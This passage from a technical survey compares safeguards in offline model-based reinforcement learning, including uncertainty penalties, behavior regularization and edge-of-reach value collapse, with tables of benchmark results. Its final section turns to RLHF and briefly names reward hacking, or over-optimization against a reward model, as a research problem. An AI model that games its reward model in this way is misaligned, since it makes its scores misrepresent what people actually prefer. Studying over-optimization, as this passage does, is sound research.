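
where μ(π) is an upper limit on the error in the policy's estimated value, usually a sum of uncertainties along its path. The loss is therefore small if some good policy has a well-understood path, however little the data reveal about other policies. MOPO's guarantee has the same form. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a version in which the loss is at most twice the discounted uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. Building on earlier work by Jin, Yang and Wang, they note that no algorithm can remove all of this loss, because part of it comes from gaps in the data.

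For behavior regularization, Buckman and colleagues study a penalty of α/(1 − γ)² times the total variation distance between a policy and the behavior policy in each state. The guarantee now weakens with a good policy's distance from the behavior policy as well as with its uncertainty. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the behavior policy turns left or right with equal probability at every junction. A policy that always turns left is at a distance of 0.5, so at α = 1 its penalty is 50 per step and 500 over the run, although no return can exceed 10. The guaranteed return is then little more than the behavior policy's. The trained policy already becomes a pure imitation of the behavior policy once α reaches 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here.

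A distance penalty is an uncertainty penalty that uses the crudest possible estimate of error. Buckman and colleagues split a policy's uncertainty into the behavior policy's own uncertainty and the change caused by taking different actions from it. If every action is assigned the largest possible error, 1/(1 − γ), the second part becomes the distance penalty. Any better valid estimate gives a tighter bound.

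With unlimited logs from the same behavior policy, the model would learn that C is worth 0.1, and the ensemble's disagreement would disappear. A policy trained with the uncertainty penalty would then choose B and earn 0.7. A policy trained with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would still earn only 0.59, because the penalty would keep pulling it toward A.

Buckman and colleagues conclude that research should move away from distance penalties, but that conclusion depends on having a valid uncertainty estimate. They acknowledge that for neural networks the crude estimate was the only one available, which left distance penalties as the only option with theoretical support. Ensembles give finer estimates, but Singh's tests show that these can be far too small. Buckman and colleagues' argument is also about penalties on the distance between action probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a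 support constraint, which would let the policy always turn left without penalty.

Deng and colleagues combine an uncertainty penalty with a KL penalty that fades during training. Their bound contains a term for the optimal policy's distance from the behavior policy, but this term shrinks with the square root of the number of training rounds. The uncertainty term does not shrink. (The bound applies to returns that still include the fading KL penalty.)

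### What the COMBO paper found

Yu and colleagues compared COMBO with MOPO, MOReL and CQL on three tasks whose rewards differ from those the logged policies were trained on. Two are the jumping and angled-running tasks from the MOPO paper. In the third, the logged data come from a robot arm rewarded for opening a door, and the new policy has to close it.

| Task | Average logged run | Best logged run | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
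|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping | −1,023 | 1,809 | 741 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 867 | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Robot arm, closing the door | 5% | 100% | 37% | 66% | 43% | 98% |

CQL, which has a similar effect to behavior regularization, did worst on all three tasks. On the jumping task, it did not match the best logged run. The differences were much smaller on the angled-running task, where COMBO was 12% ahead of CQL. On the door task, 5% of the logged runs succeeded, so a policy could improve greatly by imitating those runs.

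These results suggest that staying close to the logs gives up improvement when the task changes. But CQL is the only one of the four methods without a learned model, so its low scores could also come from having no simulated data. Yu and colleagues also tested a simple combination of CQL with simulated data, but they report it separately.

Their D4RL comparison, which does include Wu and colleagues' BRAC, covers HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with four kinds of logs for each robot. The "medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" contains the data from that policy's training. "Medium-expert" mixes that policy's runs with an expert's. The table averages the published scores over the three robots and uses the BRAC variant with a value penalty.

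| Logs | Cloning | BRAC | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 21.2 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 52.8 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Medium-replay | 20.5 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 41.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 101.5 |

COMBO has the highest score on eight of the 12 datasets. The paper reports nine, but that includes one where cloning scored 111.9 and COMBO scored 111.1.

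MOPO did much better than BRAC on the varied medium-replay logs, and BRAC did better on the narrow medium logs. This fits a pattern Yu and colleagues mention, that methods with a learned model tend to do better on diverse data and methods without one on narrow data. Which method scores higher can change from one dataset to another. On Walker2d's medium logs, BRAC scored 81.1, MOPO 17.8 and MOReL 77.8. On Hopper's medium-replay logs, BRAC scored 0.6, MOPO 67.5 and MOReL 93.6.

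None of these differences can be attributed to the safeguard alone, because BRAC uses no learned model. Yu and colleagues also took the scores from different papers, using the D4RL paper for BRAC and cloning and the original papers for MOPO and MOReL. Deng and colleagues warn that the D4RL paper's scores are based on an early version of the datasets, which had errors that could lead to wrong conclusions.

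### The same methods in one codebase

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, reimplemented 12 methods with as few differences in code as possible. Instead of BRAC they tested ReBRAC, a later version that sets separate penalties for the policy and the value function and also uses deeper networks and larger batches. The averages over the same three robots look very different:

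| Logs | Cloning | ReBRAC | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 21.5 |
| Medium | 54.0 | 83.9 | 66.9 | 38.5 | 53.3 |
| Medium-replay | 28.7 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 37.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium-expert | 73.7 | 108.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| Expert | 103.7 | 109.0 | 40.1 | 24.3 | 41.5 |

Here ReBRAC, the behavior-regularized method, led on every type of dataset except random data. On expert logs, where there is little left to improve, ReBRAC and behavior cloning kept the expert's performance, while the three methods with a learned model lost more than half of it.

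In these results, the two datasets no longer conflict. On Walker2d's medium logs, ReBRAC scored 84.3, MOPO 81.3 and MOReL 16.4. On Hopper's medium-replay logs, ReBRAC scored 84.4, MOPO 86.3 and MOReL 47.4. ReBRAC and MOPO are about equal on both datasets, while MOReL's previously strong result is now a poor one. BRAC's 0.6 on the Hopper logs is therefore weak evidence about behavior regularization in general.

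The new scores also have problems. COMBO scored 111.1 on Hopper's medium-expert logs in its own paper but 2.8 in this codebase, so its results depend heavily on the implementation or the settings. Scores also varied widely between training runs; MOReL's score of 16.4, for example, has a standard deviation of 36.9 over five runs.

Jackson and colleagues tested MOPO, MOReL and COMBO on tasks other than walking and hopping, including mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen, and found that none of the three beat behavior cloning on any of these datasets. The researchers attribute this partly to settings that suit only the walking and hopping robots on which the methods were developed.

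### Tests that keep the model fixed

A fair test would train two policies in the same learned model, one with each safeguard. Buckman and colleagues did this in a small gridworld, where both the model and its uncertainty can be calculated from transition counts. In one experiment, they used 2,000 logged steps and varied the behavior that produced them from random to optimal. In another, they increased the log from one step to 200,000. The results broadly matched their theory. As the data grew, the policy trained with the uncertainty penalty approached the best possible return, while the one trained with the distance penalty did not.

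They could not repeat this comparison with neural networks because they lacked a suitable uncertainty estimate. Their tests on four simplified Atari games compared a distance penalty only with plain imitation and with no safeguard. In Freeway, the distance penalty barely improved on imitation. Training without a safeguard came close to the best possible score for some mixtures of data, so in those cases the penalty prevented a large improvement.

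Jackson and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison with MoBRAC, which applies ReBRAC to rollouts from MOPO's learned model. MoBRAC beat the earlier model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. But it also replaces MOPO's learning algorithm, which accounts for some of the difference. Its model-training and rollout settings come from MOPO. If these include MOPO's reward penalty, the test measures the effect of adding behavior regularization to an uncertainty penalty, not of replacing one with the other.

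*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) shows that behavior regularization can work in rollouts without an ensemble. Its method, MoMo, trains a network to output a certainty near 1 for logged state-action pairs and near 0 for random actions. Low certainty counts against an action in both the policy update and the value estimate. MoMo multiplies the certainties along each rollout and stops the rollout when the product falls below 0.95. If each step has a certainty of 0.995, the rollout stops at the eleventh step.

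MoMo averaged 80.9 on the 12 walking and hopping datasets with a single learned model and one group of settings. Adding the learned model raised its scores by 21.5% on average, which suggests much of the gap between BRAC and the model-based methods could come from the simulated data. Removing the value penalty while keeping the policy penalty lowered the total score by 12.5%. The largest drop was on Hopper's medium-replay dataset, from 104.0 to 68.1, but scores improved on two of the three random datasets.

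Deng and colleagues removed each safeguard in turn from their method, SCORE, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several value functions and has no learned model. Without the uncertainty penalty, performance on Walker2d's medium-replay logs fell sharply. Without the cloning term, the uncertainty estimates on Hopper's medium logs rose quickly and then fluctuated wildly. The cloning term keeps the policy near the data early in training, when the value functions' disagreement is not yet a reliable measure of uncertainty. But if the term's weight is never reduced, the policy converges too early to mediocre behavior when the logs mix data from good and bad policies.

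None of these experiments swaps behavior regularization for an uncertainty penalty while keeping the same neural model and learning algorithm. The gridworld supports the theoretical ranking only when the uncertainty estimate is valid.

### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

A policy that can learn from the results of its actions can also try an uncertain action and stop if the result is bad. If the three-action choice came up 100 times in a row, the policy could take C once, get 0.1, and take B from then on. Its average return would be 0.694, close to the best possible 0.7. If C were worth 1.0 instead, the policy could keep taking it.

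*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents NEUBAY, a method built on this idea. NEUBAY maximizes a policy's average return over a posterior, a probability distribution over the models that could be true given the data. A conservative method instead maximizes the policy's return in the worst model that fits the data. NEUBAY's policy depends on the history of the run, so it can use what has happened so far to infer which model is closest to reality.

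The first test of the idea was a choice between two slot machines. The logs contain only one machine, which pays out half the time. With a strong enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always plays that machine. The Bayesian agent tries the unknown machine before choosing, which loses a little reward if that machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. Suppose ten tries out of 100 are enough to decide. If the unknown machine pays out 1% of the time, the agent averages 0.45 instead of 0.5. If it pays out 99% of the time, the agent averages 0.99.

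This kind of learning works only if the agent can survive bad outcomes and recognize them. If action C destroyed the robot, even one trial would be unacceptable.

For the robot tasks, NEUBAY works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks on the logs to approximate the posterior. Each uses layer normalization, which rescales its internal signals and limits how far one predicted step can move the state.
2. Start a rollout from a logged history and pick one network at random to supply all the predictions.
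3. Run a policy with memory until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value on any logged step. Subtract nothing from the rewards.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated runs.

The rollouts often last between 64 and 512 steps, while some other methods allow ten or fewer. Ni and colleagues found that long rollouts are essential once the penalty is removed. When they stopped rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged steps, the average D4RL score for walking and hopping fell from 80.1 to 22.5. A value estimate from a rollout of H steps adds up H predicted rewards, then adds the value function's estimate of the remaining return, weighted by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.08 after 256, so an overestimated value function does much less harm in a long rollout.

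NEUBAY had the best average score to date on seven of 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. Its results depended strongly on the data:

- On 11 datasets of low quality, it was among the best methods on five and did reasonably well on ten.
- On seven datasets of medium quality with fairly broad coverage, it was among the best on five and never failed.
- On 15 datasets of medium quality with narrow coverage, it was among the best on three and fell short on ten.

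On random Walker2d data, NEUBAY scored 34.1, compared with 27.9 for the best earlier method. On Hopper's medium logs it scored 54.2, while MoMo scored 110.8. It also trailed in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, averaging 28.8 compared with 64.9 for the best other method with a learned model. Ni and colleagues attribute the failures on narrow data to large model errors that the ensemble does not represent well.

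They also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied only its weight, which directly measures how much improvement a penalty gives up in one ensemble. The averages leave out a few tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and hopping | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL, similar robots with narrower logs | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
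| Adroit, a robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty lowered the average score on every benchmark, and in AntMaze even a weak one removed most of the improvement. But a penalty greatly improved results on some individual datasets. It raised the score on Hopper's medium logs from 54.2 to 105.8 and on its random logs from 24.5 to 48.2, though the best weight differed between the two. The comparison also favors the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for that version, separately for each dataset, using real returns.

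Learning during the run explains only part of NEUBAY's success. A version without memory still averaged 75.8 on the D4RL walking and hopping tasks and did slightly better than the full method on NeoRL. But in AntMaze, where the policy has to discover the layout of the maze, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

NEUBAY is still somewhat conservative, since it ends rollouts where the ensemble disagrees too much. The 2026 conference version is worded more carefully. Its title is *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, and its abstract describes NEUBAY as competitive with the leading conservative methods, whereas the earlier abstract described it as generally matching or surpassing them.

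## Setting the strength of a safeguard and detecting failure

After picking a safeguard, a developer must still decide how strong to make it, how long rollouts should run, how much of each training batch should come from the logs, and when to stop training. These choices can matter more than the method. Yu and colleagues found that COMBO scored 1.9 on Walker2d's medium logs with a coefficient β of 0.5, and 81.9 with a β of 5.

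The settings also depend on one another. MOPO and MOReL use the largest value over the ensemble as their uncertainty score, so adding networks tends to raise the score, and the same weight then gives a larger penalty. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation changes much less with the number of networks, which makes its weight easier to set.

### The cost of tuning with real trials

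In most published work, researchers train a policy for each candidate setting, run every policy in the real task and report the best. The BRAC experiments used six learning rates and five penalty strengths, which gives 30 policies. Testing each one ten times would take 300 real runs, many of them with bad policies. Offline training is meant to avoid such runs, and a developer able to do them could have used them as training data instead.

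Tuning also distorts comparisons, because a reported score reflects the tuning effort as well as the algorithm. Jackson and colleagues therefore define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each setting. To evaluate a method, they train 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges and repeatedly pick eight at random. A bandit algorithm chooses which of the eight to run next, and each run yields one noisy return. The method's score after a given number of runs is the true average return of the policy that looks best at that point. These scores show how many real runs it takes to find a method's good settings.

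### Tuning from logged data alone

COMBO's rule uses the average value of simulated state-action pairs minus the average value of logged ones, a difference that training already computes. The developer trains a policy with each candidate setting and keeps the one with the lowest difference. Yu and colleagues reason that a low difference means the value function does not overestimate unfamiliar pairs. The table gives six of the nine datasets on which they compared two values of β.

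| Logs | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 5 | Difference, β = 0.5 | Difference, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 55.1 | 9.3 | 28.9 | 283.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 89.4 | 90.0 | 189.8 | 6.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 75.0 | 97.2 | −740.7 | −2,035.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.1 | 75.3 | −705.6 | −64.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 1.9 | 81.9 | 51.5 | −1,991.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 10.3 | 103.3 | −788.3 | −3,891.4 |

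On all nine datasets, the setting with the lower difference also had the higher score. The rule selected the smaller β on five of the nine, even though a larger β directly reduces the difference.

The rule also set f, the share of logged data in each batch, to 0.8 for Walker2d's medium and medium-expert logs and 0.5 elsewhere. f mattered less than β. On Walker2d's medium logs, COMBO scored 81.9 with f = 0.8 and 70.9 with f = 0.5. On Hopper's medium logs, it scored 93.8 with f = 0.8 and 97.2 with f = 0.5.

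COMBO's results still depend partly on real trials. Yu and colleagues took their rollout lengths from MOPO's defaults (one step for Walker2d, five for HalfCheetah and Hopper), and they note that MOPO's settings were tuned on real returns. They also do not prove that the rule works in general.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a procedure called TOReL that can tune other methods:

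1. Train an ensemble on the logs. Choose its settings to minimize E + V, where E is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction and V is the variance among the networks' predictions. Both are scaled by the predicted noise.
2. If the policy will train in this ensemble, also require E and V to be about equal. When E is much larger, the networks are confident but wrong.
3. Train a policy with each candidate setting, run it in the ensemble, and keep the setting with the highest median predicted return.

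The sum E + V, which they call the posterior information loss, comes with a guarantee. If I is its largest value for any policy, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

2R_max √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ)))

where R_max is the largest possible shortfall, and the policy is the one with the best average return over the ensemble. At γ = 0.99, this bound is informative only if I is below about 0.003 nats. Moreover, the developer can measure E only on logged pairs, although the guarantee concerns the pairs that a policy visits. The sum is therefore more useful for comparing settings than for certifying a policy.

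Step 3 relies on predicted return, which is a poor check on a policy trained in the same model. This is less of a problem for a model-free method such as ReBRAC, because its policies have not been optimized against the ensemble's errors. Fellows and colleagues found TOReL particularly effective with ReBRAC. Across four algorithms, predicted return had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real return in 18 of 28 tuning tasks, but it would not have been a reliable guide in the other ten. On four robot tasks, tuning ReBRAC with a bandit algorithm needed 5,000 to 36,000 additional real samples to match TOReL.

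A companion method, SOReL, estimates how well a policy will perform before it is deployed. On small HalfCheetah datasets, predicted returns varied widely across the ensemble, and E and V were out of balance. Both are reasons not to deploy the policy. With more data, the estimates came close to the real returns. On Hopper, E and V were balanced, but the predictions still varied widely. Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets to be diverse, so the estimates may be less reliable on less diverse data.

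### Rollout length and penalty weight

Long rollouts accumulate the model's errors. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) points out that short rollouts instead accumulate biases in the value function. For example, looking 100 steps ahead with five-step rollouts requires a chain of 20 value estimates, each of which can pass its error to the one before.

MOPO's developers tried only the values 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight and the rollout length. Lu and colleagues searched much wider ranges, with rollouts of up to 50 steps, and also varied the uncertainty score and the number of networks. The table shows some of the best settings they found, with MOPO's score in the same codebase for comparison.

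| Logs | Penalty weight | Rollout length | Score | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 37.3 | 42 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 39.1 | 43 | 105.8 | 24.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1.0 | 37 | 97.1 | 46.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 5.9 | 6 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 4.6 | 5 | 104.2 | 67.6 |

Across 12 datasets, the average rose from 34.2 to 65.2. Lu and colleagues conclude that longer rollouts with larger penalties typically do better. The evidence is stronger for longer rollouts than for larger penalties, because the best rollout length exceeded five steps on ten datasets but the best penalty weight exceeded 5 on only six. The weights also multiply different scores, so they are not directly comparable.

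Tuning each dataset separately is unrealistic without real trials, so Lu and colleagues also tested a single configuration on all 12 datasets. It used 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation, and a penalty weight that adjusts itself during training to meet a fixed target. Its average score was 49.0, 43% higher than that of MOPO tuned separately on each dataset.

Their explanation is that errors along a rollout often come in spikes instead of growing steadily, and that a rollout can return to realistic states after a spike. If the penalty is high at the spikes, the policy can still learn from the remaining steps.

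The model must also be able to predict that far ahead. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained some models of the ANYmal D robot on eight-step rollouts and others on rollouts that continued until the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold, so these rollouts grew longer as the models improved. At 32 steps the eight-step models were slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.274 against 0.288 (in standard deviations of the state variables). At 160 steps they were less accurate, with an error of 0.458 against 0.389. A developer who compared the models only at 32 steps would therefore choose the less accurate kind for long rollouts.

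In the same September 2026 study, Zymla and colleagues reproduced RWM-U's policy training with several penalty weights and ran the policies in a separate physics simulation. Without a penalty, the policy earned the most reward in the learned model and visited more uncertain states. A larger penalty weight λ lowered the reward in the model and brought it closer to the reward in the simulation.

A smaller gap between predicted and real return does not always mean a better policy. Suppose a weight of 1 gives a predicted return of 20 and a real return of 14, while a weight of 5 gives a predicted return of 11 and a real return of 10. The larger weight makes the prediction more trustworthy but produces a worse policy.

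It is also difficult to decide when to stop training without real trials. Lu and colleagues therefore report the average over the last ten rounds of policy training instead of the best round, so a setting that alternates between excellent and terrible policies counts as a poor choice.

### Why a perfect model can make training collapse

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether model error is the only problem by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and changing nothing else in the training procedure. If model error were the only problem, a more accurate model would never hurt. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE (a later method of the same kind) become zero, and the three methods become the same unpenalized algorithm. The table compares MOBILE with RAVL,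 the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Logs | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
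| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With true dynamics, MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5. Sims and colleagues call this a complete failure. That description fits five of the nine datasets, but two of the HalfCheetah results barely changed.

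Short rollouts cause this. Suppose the logs cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, each step moves the agent by at most one position, and rollouts last five steps.

1. A rollout can reach position 15, but only on its fifth and last step, after starting at 10.
2. Training updates the value of the state in which a step begins, using the value of the state in which it ends. Steps end at position 15 but never begin there, so training uses its value without ever updating it.
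3. Suppose the network happens to assign position 15 a value of 50, although its real value is 0. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards on the way, the updates give position 14 a value of 49.5 and position 10 a value of about 48.
4. The policy chooses actions with high values, so it heads for position 15. More rollouts end there, but none continues long enough to reveal the mistake.
5. Raising a neural network's value at position 14 tends to raise it at 15 too. This raises the next target for 14, and the values can grow without limit.

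Sims and colleagues call position 15 an edge-of-reach state, a state that some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. An underestimate there does little harm because the policy avoids that position.

The same thing appears to happen with learned models. On Walker2d's medium-expert logs, training without a penalty produced values above 10¹⁰. False rewards could explain this only if they were around 10⁸ per step, but the average predicted reward was 3.96, the same as the true one. The policy was therefore not exploiting errors in the model's predictions. (A reward of 3.96 per step corresponds to a value of about 400. The difference of −3,891 that COMBO's rule preferred on this dataset thus cannot reflect real returns, although the rule ranked the two settings correctly.)

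Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simple task with perfect dynamics, where a point moves around a plane. Episodes last 30 steps, but training rollouts last ten. The policy improved for about 25 epochs, then began to move toward states it had not yet visited, and collapsed after about 160 epochs. Supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

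RAVL, short for reach-aware value learning, does not need the correct values. It trains several value functions, usually ten, and updates each toward the lowest estimate for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

Where training has covered a state, the value functions roughly agree, so using their minimum changes the estimate little. At an edge-of-reach state, they differ. If three of them assign position 15 values of 50, 5 and −20, the update uses −20, which gives the policy no incentive to go there. An extra term in training keeps the value functions from becoming too similar.

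With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO, even though it has no penalty for model error. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier uncertainty penalties worked largely by accident. Ensemble disagreement tends to rise away from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, so penalizing disagreement keeps the policy away from those states. The collapse under true dynamics is more convincing than their direct evidence for this overlap, which is modest. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the variance among RAVL's value functions.

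A high D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that an uncertainty penalty detects model errors. But Sims and colleagues point out that models of these benchmark tasks are highly accurate, and RAVL did better with an uncertainty penalty on tasks with camera images. A developer with a less accurate model may need both RAVL and an uncertainty penalty.

Longer rollouts also reduce the problem, which is how *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* justifies those in NEUBAY.

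### Would behavior regularization escape?

A KL penalty depends on how far the policy is from the behavior policy, so it does not vanish when the model becomes perfect. This suggests that behavior regularization would hold up better than an uncertainty penalty, but Sims and colleagues did not test this.

Their analysis gives some support. For an update to be sound, training must have covered both the next state and the action the policy takes there. The uncovered part is usually the action when there is no learned model and the state when short rollouts are used. Behavior regularization constrains actions directly and states only indirectly. If a rollout starts in a logged state and the policy behaves much like the behavior policy, the rollout will usually end in a state similar to those in the logs, where training has updated the values.

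This protection is incomplete. A series of well-covered actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state, as with the ten left turns, and a support constraint does not penalize this. A moderate KL penalty also cannot outweigh a value of 10¹⁰, so it would have to keep the policy away from edge-of-reach states before their values started to grow. Running a behavior-regularized policy in the true simulator with five-step rollouts would show whether regularization prevents this failure.

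Sims and colleagues expect COMBO to fail as models improve, but their experiment tests only uncertainty penalties. COMBO's penalty would still apply if the model were perfect. However, if it lowers values only where simulated steps begin, it would directly lower the value of position 14 in the corridor but affect position 15 only through the network's generalization.

### Combining the safeguards

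Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, combine behavior regularization with several uncertainty checks. Their method, MoReBRAC, trains the policy with ReBRAC and adds simulated steps that pass the following filters:

1. A variational autoencoder, similar to the one in MOOSE, scores how familiar the step is. MoReBRAC discards unfamiliar steps and ends the rollout at very unfamiliar ones.
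2. Small changes to the input must not change the prediction much.
3. Three predictions, each with a different random part of the network switched off, must roughly agree.

MoReBRAC then divides the reward R of the less familiar steps that remain by 1 + K(l − p), where p is the familiarity score, l a threshold and K a constant. If K(l − p) is 0.5, a reward of 3 becomes 2, but a reward of −3 becomes −2, so the formula makes unfamiliar steps with negative rewards more attractive. Subtracting a penalty, as MOPO does, avoids this.

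Training begins with logged data only. Later batches contain 60% logged steps, 30% simulated steps and 10% steps with especially high or low rewards.

The combination improved the overall average only slightly, with MoReBRAC scoring 76.9 across 12 datasets and ReBRAC 76.3. MoReBRAC did better on random logs (23.0 against 18.7) but worse on expert logs (102.4 against 106.1). Agand and Chen attribute the drop on expert logs to simulated steps diluting data that were already close to optimal. The gain on random logs is hard to interpret because they trained the world model on D4RL datasets of every quality, including expert runs, while ReBRAC had only the random logs.

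They also removed one component at a time, with three training runs for each version:

| Component removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9 |
| Autoencoder | 29.6 |
| Reward reduction | 66.7 |
| Agreement between three predictions | 72.6 |
| Mixed batches | 75.1 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | 75.3 |
| Prioritized steps | 76.2 |

Without the autoencoder, MoReBRAC did far worse than ReBRAC, which uses no simulated data. Behavior regularization therefore did not protect the policy from badly filtered rollouts, even though most of each batch came from the logs. The experiment cannot show whether prediction errors or edge-of-reach states caused the failure. Agand and Chen never removed the behavior regularization, so its contribution is also unknown.

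### Warning signs

Many failures show up in numbers that training already produces. If rewards never exceed 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 500, so a value estimate of 600 must be wrong. The simulated rewards then help identify the cause. Value estimates that climb while these rewards stay normal suggest edge-of-reach states, whereas simulated rewards well above any in the logs suggest model exploitation.

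Detecting a fall in real return requires a separate simulator or a few supervised real runs. Ensemble disagreement cannot replace these, and it can also miss simulated steps that are far from the logged data. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at identifying the 10% of simulated steps with the largest errors, but 0.79 at identifying the 10% farthest from the logged data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring each step's distance to the nearest logged state-action pair can reveal unfamiliar steps that disagreement misses.

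| Warning sign | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Values keep growing while simulated rewards stay normal | Rollouts end in states whose values training uses but never updates | Use the lowest of several value functions, or lengthen the rollouts |
| Predicted return rises while real return falls | The policy is exploiting model errors that the safeguard misses or penalizes too weakly | Strengthen the safeguard; if that fails, change the uncertainty score or collect data where the policy goes |
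| Disagreement is low far from the logged data | The model extrapolates well, or all the networks share a mistake | Test the model on data from other policies; until then, add a limit on distance from the logs |
| The policy barely differs from cloning | The penalty is too strong, or the logs leave little to improve | Lower the coefficient or switch to a support constraint; for expert logs, consider keeping the clone |
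| Simulated episodes shrink to a few steps | The penalty exceeds the reward for continuing | Lower the penalty weight, and reset it whenever the ensemble changes |
| The networks agree closely but predict held-out logs badly | The ensemble is overconfident | Train fully separate networks and rescale the uncertainty score |

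## KL penalties and reward-model ensembles in language-model training

In language-model training, unlike in the robot experiments, researchers have changed only the safeguard while keeping the policy, the algorithm, and the kind of learned predictor the same. The predictor is a reward model rather than a model of the environment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Researchers then train a language model to write responses that score well. Model exploitation in this setting is usually called reward hacking or over-optimization.

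Language-model training is simpler than training in a learned environment. The next state is always the text so far plus the new token (a word or piece of a word), so transition errors cannot build up, and only the reward model's score can be wrong. The developer also has the reference policy's exact probabilities and does not need to train a clone to estimate them. However, the reward model often learns from responses written by people or other models, so a policy can stay close to the reference and still produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

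### The penalty on each token

The reward model's score arrives only with the last token of a response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, while every token carries its own share of the KL penalty. For token a_t after text s_t, the reward is

r̂_t = r_t − λ ln [ π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ]

where π_ref is the reference policy and λ the KL coefficient. The term r_t is zero until the last token, where it equals the score. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The log-ratios are 1.61, 0 and −0.69, which add up to 0.92. With λ = 0.1 and a score of 2, the whole response earns 1.91. The third token earns a small bonus because the policy chose it less often than the reference would. Averaged over the policy's own responses, these sums equal the KL divergence for whole responses.

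### Five reward models and a small KL penalty

Asking people to judge responses throughout training would cost too much. Most studies of over-optimization therefore follow a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which replaces human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels comparisons between responses, and the researchers train smaller reward models on those labels. They can check the policy's gold score at any time.

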